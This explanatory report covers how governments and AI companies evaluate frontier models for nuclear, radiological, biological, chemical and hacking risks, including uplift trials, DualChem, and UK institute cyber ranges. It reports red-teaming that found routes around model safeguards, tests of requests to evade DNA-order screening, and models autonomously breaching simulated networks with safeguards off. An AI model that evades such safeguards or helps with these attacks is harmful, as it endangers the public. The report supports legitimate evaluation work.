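The strongest reason to doubt that chatbots add much nuclear risk is that a bomb maker still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which a chatbot cannot supply. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* presents a model in which AI quickly speeds up design work, but the supply of material and the laws of physics impose "hard stops". International controls on nuclear technology also concentrate on the acquisition of such material. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) explains that nuclear specialists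 use the word "safeguards" for measures that aim to detect the misuse of nuclear material or technology early enough to deter the spread of weapons.

The groups that could overcome this obstacle are mainly states, which have their own scientists and could run an open-weight model on their own computers, where Anthropic's classifier would not apply. For them, AI might shorten a programme rather than make it possible. That could still be dangerous if it left inspectors less time to notice. In the 2025 paper's model, risk climbs steeply if the international community delays ambitious improvements to detection technology beyond about the third year.

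Neither side has shown publicly how much a frontier model helps with nuclear weapon design. The NNSA may know, at least for the versions of Claude it tested. It could contribute to the debate without revealing secrets by publishing one general finding, such as whether any model had helped specialists more than a good search engine would.

### What is known of radiological testing

A radiological weapon harms people with radiation or contamination, without a nuclear explosion. The best-known type is the dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material. Such weapons would usually kill far fewer people than a nuclear bomb, but they are much easier to make because they need neither plutonium nor enriched uranium. Hospitals and factories routinely use radioactive sources.

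The law also makes radiological risks easier to study. Most information about dirty bombs falls outside the definition of Restricted Data, so a company has more freedom to write questions and mark answers without government help. Officials could still classify some of this information, such as security weaknesses at a particular site, on other grounds.

Official accounts almost always mention radiological risks together with nuclear ones. Biden's 2024 memorandum assigned both to the Energy Department, and the Opus 4.6 system card describes the NNSA as testing Claude for both. No separate radiological finding is public. Anthropic's description of the classifier refers to nuclear weapons throughout, and the 94.8% detection rate is for "nuclear weapons queries". It is unclear whether the classifier would flag someone planning a dirty bomb.

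The most detailed public evidence comes from Amazon, which tested an unreleased frontier model with the consultancy Nemesys Insights. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, for which 527 people with limited scientific training were recruited to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Participants in the radiological part had to have passed at least one radiation-related college-level course, but could not have a physics degree.

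Each participant received a scenario with a target, a weapon type and a one-page profile of an imaginary attacker. In the radiological scenario, a lone attacker with $7,500 wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. The researchers divided participants into three groups:

- 43 wrote a plan using only the internet and then revised it with the model's help
- 42 wrote a plan using only the internet
- 35 wrote a plan with the model's help from the start.

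This design let the researchers measure uplift by comparing plans written with the model against plans written without it, and by comparing revised plans against the same people's first attempts. At least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or security graded each plan without knowing whether the model had helped. An improvement counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, equaled at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones.

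Only the radiological plans met this standard. The clearest gains were in the technical quality of plans that participants wrote with the model from the start. The experts rated 68% of the model-assisted radiological plans as showing expert-level instruction or better. Their lowest average estimates for these plans were a 23% chance of delivering a weapon and a 21% chance of causing mass casualties.

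Before the model's wider release, Amazon added training data aimed at the weaknesses the test had exposed and updated the system that filters the model's conversations. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when they retested it. They also acknowledge that experts can only guess whether a plan would work, since nobody can ethically carry one out. The 23% figure is best read as a way to compare plans, not as a forecast.

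The nuclear part of the study found no material uplift, but its task was quite different from the NNSA's main concern. Participants played a black-market smuggler with $75,000 who had to obtain nuclear material, transport it and get it across a border, but did not have to design a weapon. The experts judged 26% of the model-assisted plans to contain expert-level instruction, and their lowest average estimate of success was 8%. The result suggests that this model was not much help to an inexperienced smuggler, but the study did not test whether it could help a trained physicist with a bomb.

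The contrast between the two results weakens the case for testing nuclear and radiological risk together. A model might pass every question about weapon design and still help someone plan a dirty bomb, which requires knowledge that is less secret and materials that are easier to find.

### Other companies and the Energy Department

OpenAI has close ties to the nuclear weapons laboratories, but most public information about those ties concerns the use of its models, not tests of the models' dangers. In August 2025 the NNSA (2025) announced that Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, was running OpenAI's o-series reasoning models for national security research. The laboratory had moved Venado to a classified network earlier that year. Los Alamos shares the machine with researchers at Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

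Safety was a smaller part of the arrangement. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories*, OpenAI promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice on AI safety from its researchers with security clearances. If they also had the right training and a need to know, these researchers could discuss secret findings that Anthropic's uncleared engineers could not see.

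OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory had previously worked together on safety, studying whether advanced models could help create biological weapons. OpenAI wrote that it expected this to lead to wider work on chemical, radiological and nuclear risks. Los Alamos says it also helped assess the reasoning abilities of OpenAI's o1 model. Neither statement describes a completed test for nuclear risks. One may have taken place in secret, since the NNSA has little reason to announce such work and Anthropic revealed its own partnership about seven months after red teaming began.

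The laboratories' use of these models is somewhat relevant to the dispute over nuclear risk, because it suggests that the NNSA thinks a commercial model can help its scientists. But those scientists already have years of training, secret data and powerful simulation programs. A model that saves them time on coding or data analysis might be of little use to someone without these.

In June 2026 the NNSA announced a cloud for Secret-level Restricted Data, which could make it easier to test AI models for nuclear risk. In principle, specialists could load a company's model there and question it about real weapon designs. In the announcement, the NNSA listed the cloud's purposes as product development, digital engineering, simulation and data analysis, but did not mention testing commercial models for risk. The cloud will also host the NNSA's first projects under the Genesis Mission, a programme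 President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery with AI.

### Whether the work with Anthropic continued in 2026

The partnership still seemed to be active in early 2026. The Opus 4.6 system card, published that February, described the NNSA's evaluations in the present tense. In an earlier announcement about the Genesis Mission, Anthropic had listed the nuclear classifier among its "past projects" with the Energy Department, which suggests that joint development of the tool was over.

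The partnership's future became doubtful later that month. On 27 February, during a dispute over the military's use of Claude, the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to the Associated Press article *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). An NNSA spokesperson told the trade publication Exchange Monitor that the Energy Department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that agencies had six months to phase out the technology, which would have given the NNSA until late August.

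The outcome of the Energy Department's review is not public, and it is uncertain whether red teaming counted as a use of Anthropic's technology under the order. Some agencies were evidently able to continue testing. An unnamed official said that US intelligence agencies had worked with Anthropic on tests using its newer Mythos model (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). Those tests concerned computer security, so they are weak evidence about whether the NNSA continued testing.

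Anthropic also changed its safety policy in February 2026. The Opus 4.6 system card had used a single threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under the new policy, the weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological risks, according to Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, likewise describes a commitment to maintain strong protections when models reach the chemical and biological thresholds. Anthropic may still have been sending models to the NNSA, but its formal weapons thresholds no longer depended on the results.

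The order to federal agencies did not require Anthropic to switch off the classifier, which the company runs itself and can operate without a government contract. Updating it could be harder without the NNSA. Anthropic does no nuclear testing of its own, so if a new model could help with a stage of weapons development that the 2025 indicators did not cover, the company would probably need the agency to find the gap.

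## Biological and chemical testing, 2024 to 2026

A company can test its own model on biology and chemistry much more freely than on nuclear weapon design. No American law automatically makes information about germs or poisons secret, and scientists have published much of the dangerous knowledge because doctors, vaccine makers and industrial chemists need it. The company can hire virologists to write difficult questions, then keep the answer key and grade the results itself.

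Materials are also easier to find. Governments guard plutonium and enriched uranium closely, but thousands of laboratories handle microbes and toxic chemicals for ordinary purposes. Practical skill is a larger part of the barrier. Someone who follows a published method word for word may still kill the cells they are trying to grow, because they have never seen what healthy cells look like. Researchers call this skill tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing the work and seldom write down. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) suggests that learning such skills is one of the main bottlenecks for a novice trying to create a known biological threat.

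Even money and scientific training may not be enough to carry out a biological attack. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had both in the early 1990s, but its attempts at biological attacks failed. In 1995 it killed more than a dozen people in the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin.

### What secret expertise could add

Governments still know things about biological and chemical weapons that companies don't. The United States had an offensive biological weapons programme until 1969, and secret records of such programmes could show which steps delayed trained teams for months and which were easy. Intelligence agencies may also know what terrorist groups have recently tried, what they managed to buy and why they gave up.

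This knowledge would help evaluators choose what to test. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* argues that a test of dangerous capabilities should specify the attacker, the tools the attacker already has and the bottleneck the model removes. A university virologist can say whether a model's answer is correct, but may not know whether it would have solved the problem that stopped a real group.

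It makes sense to keep such judgements secret, because an attacker could use a list of the decisive steps to choose where to concentrate. But records of old state programmes are a limited guide, because those programmes had large budgets and many staff and used the technology of their time. A step that was difficult in the 1960s may now be a service that a laboratory can order online.

### What followed the planned roadmap

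No agency has publicly confirmed completing the classified roadmap or the pilot project that Biden's 2024 memorandum called for. This is weak evidence that they were never completed, because a finished roadmap would have been secret.

The memorandum intended the Department of Homeland Security to help test models, but it is not publicly known whether the department has done so. The National Institutes of Health belongs to the TRAINS Taskforce, and its scientists could help judge what an ordinary laboratory can do, but whether or how the agency has taken part in the taskforce's tests is also unknown.

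The national laboratories have left more of a public record, and not only through Los Alamos's work with OpenAI. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study of ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They tried to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein fragment, some with an AI model and some with only the internet. The results slightly favoured the group with the model, but ten people are far too few to tell a real effect from chance. The study was mainly useful for showing how hard such trials are to plan and run, though it also shows that a weapons laboratory can study biological uplift openly.

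### Government tests of named models

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a model released in August 2025, describes tests of the model's biological and chemical abilities by both CAISI and the UK institute. CAISI's findings are not public. As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as "High" risk for biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, although it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could do so.

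OpenAI had made the same choice a month earlier for ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer. According to Fortune (2025), that choice triggered extra safeguards, including refusals of requests that might help produce a bioweapon and a system that flagged suspicious requests for expert review. Anthropic had also strengthened its protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company's tests, which included trials of whether the model could help with acquiring bioweapons, could not rule out dangerous uplift. In these cases the companies seem to have acted mainly out of caution and on the results of their own tests.

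The clearest public account of government work on biological safeguards concerns Britain. OpenAI reported that the UK institute began red teaming the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in May 2025. The CAISI work that OpenAI described in the same account was on agent security.

In 2026 SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks, carried out the outside evaluation of biological capabilities in the GPT-5.6 system card. It concluded that the model could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience. The UK institute also tested GPT-5.6, but the institute's capability tests that OpenAI reported were on hacking.

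SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of a later model, which SecureBio received from OpenAI on 26 October, three weeks before release. One benchmark consisted of requests for help in evading the checks that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, the model refused only 2.1% of these requests, although earlier models had refused them all. SecureBio reported this within four days, and OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request.

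When switched on, the filters blocked all the requests, so ordinary users were never exposed to this weakness in the final product. But an attacker might find a way around the filters, and OpenAI turns some of them off for trusted researchers. SecureBio also tested a version with no biological safeguards, so government agencies are not the only organizations with this kind of access.

### Questions written by experts

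Most unclassified tests use questions that specialists have written and reviewed. OpenAI used four question sets to judge whether GPT-5.6 could help a novice with laboratory work. The table compares the best score among the three GPT-5.6 models with the expert score that OpenAI used as a warning level.

| Test | Contents | Expert score | Best GPT-5.6 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 350 questions, some with images | 31% | 55.5% |
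| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 questions about errors in published methods | 54% | 43.5% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 unpublished multiple-choice questions | 80% | 84.1%, with refusals counted as correct |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 questions based on 52 methods that experts had used themselves | 36.4% | 48.0% |

For the third test, the expert score is based on the most common expert answer to each question. For the others, it is roughly the score an expert would need to outperform 80% of their peers. Each virology question comes with four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones.

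OpenAI's models exceeded its warning level on three of the four tests, and the company treated the whole model family as High risk. It said further laboratory studies might change this conclusion. It suspected that two of the tests had become too easy to distinguish between its newest models.

These scores are good evidence that a model knows things most specialists have to look up or learn from colleagues, but weaker evidence about what a user could do. In a 2024 reply to NIST's request for advice on chemical and biological AI models, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that people easily read too much into a model's success at one task.

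Evaluators have tried to make their tests more like real laboratory work, though the two described here require no hands-on experiments. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduced 100 tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes a description of another test, in which the model had to plan changes to the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory.

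### Trials with and without a model

Testing skill directly requires people in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports what the researchers describe as the largest and longest trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people from the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers off. The other 76 could use only the internet.

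The participants worked for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training and a short course on using AI, but nobody taught them laboratory methods or told them which materials to choose. The main tasks were growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

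Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three main tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the tasks. Of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, it reached 21 more often than the internet group did.

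The models were least useful for tasks that required specific DNA sequences and materials, because they often got these wrong and novices could not tell. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. This fits the idea that tacit knowledge is easier to learn from watching someone than from reading instructions.

Too few people finished the trial to rule out that AI helps. Its results are compatible with anything from a large drop in success to more than a doubling. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. A later analysis that combined all the tasks put the likely improvement at 1.4 times per task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The models tested are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate. The trial also left out obtaining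 materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps into one project.

Results were very different for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience did longer coding tasks. On three of the four tests that had expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. The models often did better alone than with a novice's help, so many of the novices were probably not using them as effectively as they could.

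This study is strong evidence that a model can give an untrained person expert-level answers. It cannot show whether that person could use the answers at a laboratory bench, and ten people are a small sample for the written tests. Some participants also had experience testing or prompting AI models, which an ordinary novice would lack.

Both trials concentrated on novices, who have the most to learn but are also the furthest from succeeding. A trained biologist could spot a wrong DNA sequence from an AI model and ask for another. In a trial reported in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with PhDs wrote significantly better plans with AI than without, though graders considered none of the plans fully workable. Trials of experts working in a real laboratory would provide better evidence about the people most likely to succeed.

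### DualChem

Chemical tests have received less attention than biological ones. OpenAI uses its biological results to set the risk level for both fields, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. Unlike a chemical, a pathogen can spread from person to person.

WMDP-Chem, a common chemistry test, is a set of public multiple-choice questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists model scores between 58.6% and 78.2%, compared with 25% for guessing, but cautions that a high score does not by itself demonstrate an ability to make chemical weapons. Because the questions are public, developers may have included them in training data, deliberately or not.

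DualChem, which Scale AI released on 28 October 2026, avoids that problem. Scale, which supplies data and tests for AI models, built it under a research agreement signed with the US centre in February 2025. DualChem is the first benchmark from that agreement. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose chemistry as the subject. Government specialists also advised on the scope of the test and how to categorise its questions.

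The benchmark has 600 questions about designing, making, purifying and checking chemicals, and about managing information. Chemists wrote them to be ambiguous, so that the same answer could help a student with an experiment or someone planning harm. This lets evaluators test how accurate a model is, whether it notices the danger and whether it answers anyway.

*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that more than 30 models answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 67%. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% on their own and 48% with AI, about the same as the average model alone.

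Models often identified a question as potentially dangerous but answered it in most cases. Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, told FedScoop that she had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they did not. The models' danger ratings also agreed only weakly with those of experts.

It is hard to say how many of these answers were mistakes. The questions are deliberately ambiguous, so a model that refused them all would be useless to honest chemists. The accuracy scores also measure general laboratory knowledge, and Sehwag does not claim that a high-scoring model could help someone make a working weapon.

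Scale has published the overall results but is keeping the test data private. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that models learn widely distributed tests, so the questions had to be ones they had never seen. Scale has not described any of the material as classified. Outside researchers cannot check the quality of the questions, but the US centre can use them to test new models without worrying that developers have trained on them.

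### Whether open studies are enough

Supporters of classified testing can argue that the open studies leave out parts of a real attack. Unlike the participants in the Boston trial, a real attacker would have to obtain a dangerous organism without being noticed and turn it into something that could harm people. Public researchers cannot ethically test all of these steps or publish which ones a model makes easier. If a model removed the obstacle that had stopped most past attempts, measuring how well novices grow cells might not reveal it.

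Companies can fill part of this gap without official secrecy. OpenAI has written four private scenarios for new biological threats and shared them with selected outside specialists. It used the scenarios to develop six less sensitive tasks for testing its safeguards. But those specialists can draw only on their own knowledge, and a company cannot find out whether its scenarios resemble the plots that intelligence agencies have seen.

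Open studies let others find their mistakes. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that developers already share many details of their tests with national AI institutes, but argues that more reviewers should see them. Testing before a release is sometimes rushed, and methods are still developing. Few people can review a classified test, because reviewers need both a clearance and the right scientific knowledge.

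Reviewers matter because even specialists can misjudge which steps are difficult. Before the Boston trial, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the main tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The researchers had expected growing cells to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, but it was easier than they thought, while assembling DNA and producing the virus were harder. A secret panel that relied on expert opinion could make the same errors without anyone outside knowing. Records from real weapons programmes would be a better guide than opinion, though they would need checking against modern equipment.

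For most questions about practical skill, open trials are therefore the better method. Researchers can use harmless stand-ins, recruit people without clearance and measure what those people achieve. Classified information is most useful before a trial, for choosing which attackers and steps to study, and afterwards, for judging whether a modest improvement would matter. DualChem used a version of this arrangement, in which government experts shaped the questions and a company built and ran the test. It is not publicly known whether the experts' advice drew on classified information.

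## British testing with defence, intelligence and cyber agencies, 2023 to 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a civilian body that works closely with defence and intelligence agencies but publishes many of its results. It began as a taskforce in 2023 and became an institute at that year's Bletchley summit, according to the UK government's official biography *Nate Burnikell*. AISI has hired its own cybersecurity and biology experts, so it needs less help from other agencies than a body with only AI specialists would.

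The institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until a government reorganisation in 2026. According to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*, the reorganisation moved responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet.

### How the institute works with each agency

The best-documented partnership is with GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute tracks how quickly models are getting better at hacking, while partners such as the NCSC publish advice for businesses.

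The institute and the NCSC have also written joint guidance on preparing cyber defences for frontier AI. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had tested Anthropic's models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their release. She said the government had then worked with the NCSC to advise companies and regulators. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records the debate.

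The institute also consulted the NCSC while building its harder simulated networks, and the NCSC reviewed the design of the hardest one. It is unclear whether the NCSC shared any classified information. It may not have needed to, because someone who has investigated real break-ins could point out that a simulated network is unrealistic without revealing how they know.

The clearest link with the rest of GCHQ is Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's chief AI officer, who became the institute's interim director in autumn 2025. He had previously overseen work to understand AI threats, according to the UK government's *Adam Beaumont*. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* predicted that his appointment would probably strengthen the institute's partnerships with intelligence agencies. He returned to GCHQ in August 2026, and Henry de Zoete, a government adviser who had helped set up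 the institute, replaced him, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

Neither Beaumont's official biography nor Transformer's article mentions GCHQ's specialists testing a frontier model with the institute, and his appointment does not show that they have. A director with his background would, however, know whom to ask at GCHQ and what they could tell him.

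The evidence about the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) is thinner. In February 2025 the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute "will" partner with Dstl to assess risks from frontier models. Ten days later Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, described the partnership as already under way, writing to the chair of a House of Commons committee that the institute's experts "collaborate closely" with Dstl to assess models' dual-use scientific abilities, meaning those useful for both ordinary research and weapons (Kyle, 2025).

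Kyle did not name a model they had assessed, say how many people were involved or report a result. Dstl is part of the Ministry of Defence. Neither Kyle nor the press release described any other link between the institute and the ministry, or mentioned shared laboratories or classified computers. Dstl studies chemical and biological weapons, so it could probably tell the institute which steps in making one are hardest, but it is not publicly known whether it has done so.

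The institute's partnership with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, is mainly about crime. In February 2025 the institute set up a criminal misuse team to do research with the ministry. One of the team's first subjects was how to stop people from using AI to make child sexual abuse images. The government described the team's work as research and did not mention joint tests of models before release.

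### What the change of name altered

Kyle announced on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would be renamed the AI Security Institute. He said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, hacking, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

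The criminal misuse team was the most concrete addition. Most of the other links the government announced that day already existed in some form. The old Safety Institute, GCHQ, the NCSC and Dstl had all been named as participants in the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a partnership launched in 2024. The new name made the institute's work with these agencies more prominent and may have made it a higher priority.

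Kyle also wrote that he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". The institute needs no agreement with the developer to test an open-weight model.

The renamed institute still had no power to demand a model from a company or delay a model's release. In the June 2026 debate, a member of the Lords called voluntary cooperation "wholly insufficient" and asked for a law to give the institute such a power. The minister did not promise one, and replied that each sector's regulators were best placed to deal with the risks in that sector.

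### The Laboratory for AI Security Research

The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) mainly studies the security of AI systems. Research of this kind might examine whether an attacker could tamper with a hospital's AI so that it misread scans, whereas a test of a frontier model might measure whether the model could help someone break into the hospital's network.

The government launched LASR at a NATO cyber conference in 2024 with £8.2 million and invited private companies to contribute, according to the article *UK points LASR at AI-based threats to national security*. Its partners include GCHQ, the NCSC, the University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast, the Alan Turing Institute and Plexal, an innovation company.

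Most of the projects these partners describe are about protecting AI systems. The University of Oxford's *New national laboratory partnership for AI security research* lists work on risks in AI supply chains and on countries' readiness for attacks. Plexal describes a collaboration with Cisco, GCHQ and the NCSC on research and demonstration projects in north-west England.

LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth* states a broader aim, to detect, disrupt and deter threats "to and from AI". Threats from AI could include a model that helps hackers, but LASR's description of its work does not mention testing any frontier model.

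According to the article on LASR's launch, the institute seemed to cover much of the same ground as LASR. Their work does overlap somewhat, because the institute also studies how to attack AI systems. In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Kanishka Narayan said the institute had run a large study of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in a model's training data. He said it had also run what he called the largest red-teaming study of AI agents to date, which found tens of thousands of vulnerabilities in sectors such as finance and healthcare.

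### Biological and chemical tests, and what the institute withholds

In the June 2026 debate, a member of the Lords said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before Anthropic released them. Some of these could reportedly have let a user extract instructions for producing dangerous substances. The peer complained that Anthropic had gone ahead with the release. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models but neither confirmed nor denied the finding.

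The peer did not say what the substances were, whether the instructions would have worked or whether Anthropic had fixed the weaknesses before release. If the account is accurate, it concerns the models' safeguards rather than their capability, as did the institute's earlier work on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.

Kyle also wrote in his letter that the abilities most relevant to national security had shown a "clear upward trend" over the previous 18 months. He gave no figures and did not distinguish between biology, chemistry and hacking.

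On publication, the minister told the Lords that the institute "publishes its findings so that others can see them". She did not say which findings it withholds for security reasons or who decides. In February 2026 the institute estimated internally how quickly models' hacking abilities were growing, but it did not release the estimate until May, along with newer results.

A working method for getting around a safeguard could help an attacker until the developer fixed the weakness, so there is good reason to treat it differently from other findings. A success rate is much less useful to an attacker because it shows that a model can do something but not how. The institute has published many such figures about hacking.

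### From puzzles to simulated company networks

The institute has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. It began by questioning models in a chat, then moved on to capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find a weakness in a computer system and use it to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

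To measure progress over time, the institute uses a set of self-contained hacking tasks like these and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It then calculates the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Starting from 16-minute tasks, models would progress to 45-minute tasks in a year at the slower rate and 94-minute tasks at the faster one. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

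These estimates are rough. The institute timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks were eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. The institute limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Without that limit, the best models succeeded so often that it could not calculate a task length for them.

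Puzzles also leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. In a February 2025 talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that capture-the-flag challenges were too simple and poorly represented the monitoring that defenders use. The institute therefore began to build cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that can include several operating systems, a realistic layout and defensive software. An attacker has to move between computers and keep track of what it has learned, which a model that is good at isolated puzzles may still fail to do.

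The institute's first well-known range, The Last Ones, simulates the network of a small, weakly defended company. The model starts with access to the network and must steal protected data from an internal database. The institute estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model gets standard security software and works without human help until it succeeds or uses up its budget of up to 100 million tokens.

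The attack has 32 steps. Evaluators group them into nine milestones so that a model gets credit for partial progress, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). The institute reports the average number of steps completed and the number of attempts in which the model finished all 32.

In April 2026 Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps over ten attempts and finished the whole 32-step attack in three of them. In the seven attempts it did not finish, it averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than the 16 averaged by the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

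### Results from April to December 2026

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. It could not finish Cooling Tower, a second range that includes industrial control equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so the institute cautioned that the failure did not show how well the model could attack the industrial equipment. A month later, a newer version of the model finished both ranges.

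| Results published | Model | Range | Attempts in which the model finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
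| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Each model had only ten attempts, so small differences in the table could easily be due to chance. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, their results would still differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time. The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models is much too large to be due to chance.

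Zero Energy was also a harder test. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security company SpecterOps. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for the model to find, but Zero Energy had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The models therefore had to find routes that the builders had not intended.

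Both Astra models did this without human help. They came up with theories about the network, tested them, and wrote or fixed software when they needed it. According to the institute, no earlier model had worked this way in its ranges. De Zoete wrote that his team had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

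GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, but it could still fail sometimes. A model with a 78% success rate would have about a 5% chance of 12 successes in a row (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), so the true rate in this test is probably at least 78%. The published count for GPT-6 Astra covers only completed runs, and it would be useful to know why any others stopped. Leaving out runs that ended because of a technical fault is reasonable, but leaving out runs where the model was stuck would overstate its success rate.

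The conditions of the test also favoured the models:

- The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary user of the public version could do.
- No security team was watching the network or trying to stop the attack.
- A setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out.

The lack of defenders may be the most important of these. Over 15 hours, a good security team would have many chances to notice an intruder and shut it out. In April the institute had written it planned to test models on networks with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. Zero Energy was better protected than the earlier ranges, but it did not test models under those conditions. The setup error makes it harder to say how often GPT-6.2 Astra would have succeeded from the intended starting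 point.

Even so, the results are strong evidence of rapid improvement. In April, the best model completed an attack on a weakly defended network three times in ten. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra could break through a network designed to be secure every time, for less than the price of many software subscriptions. The institute concluded that the results supported OpenAI's decision to place both Astra models in its "Critical" category for hacking ability.

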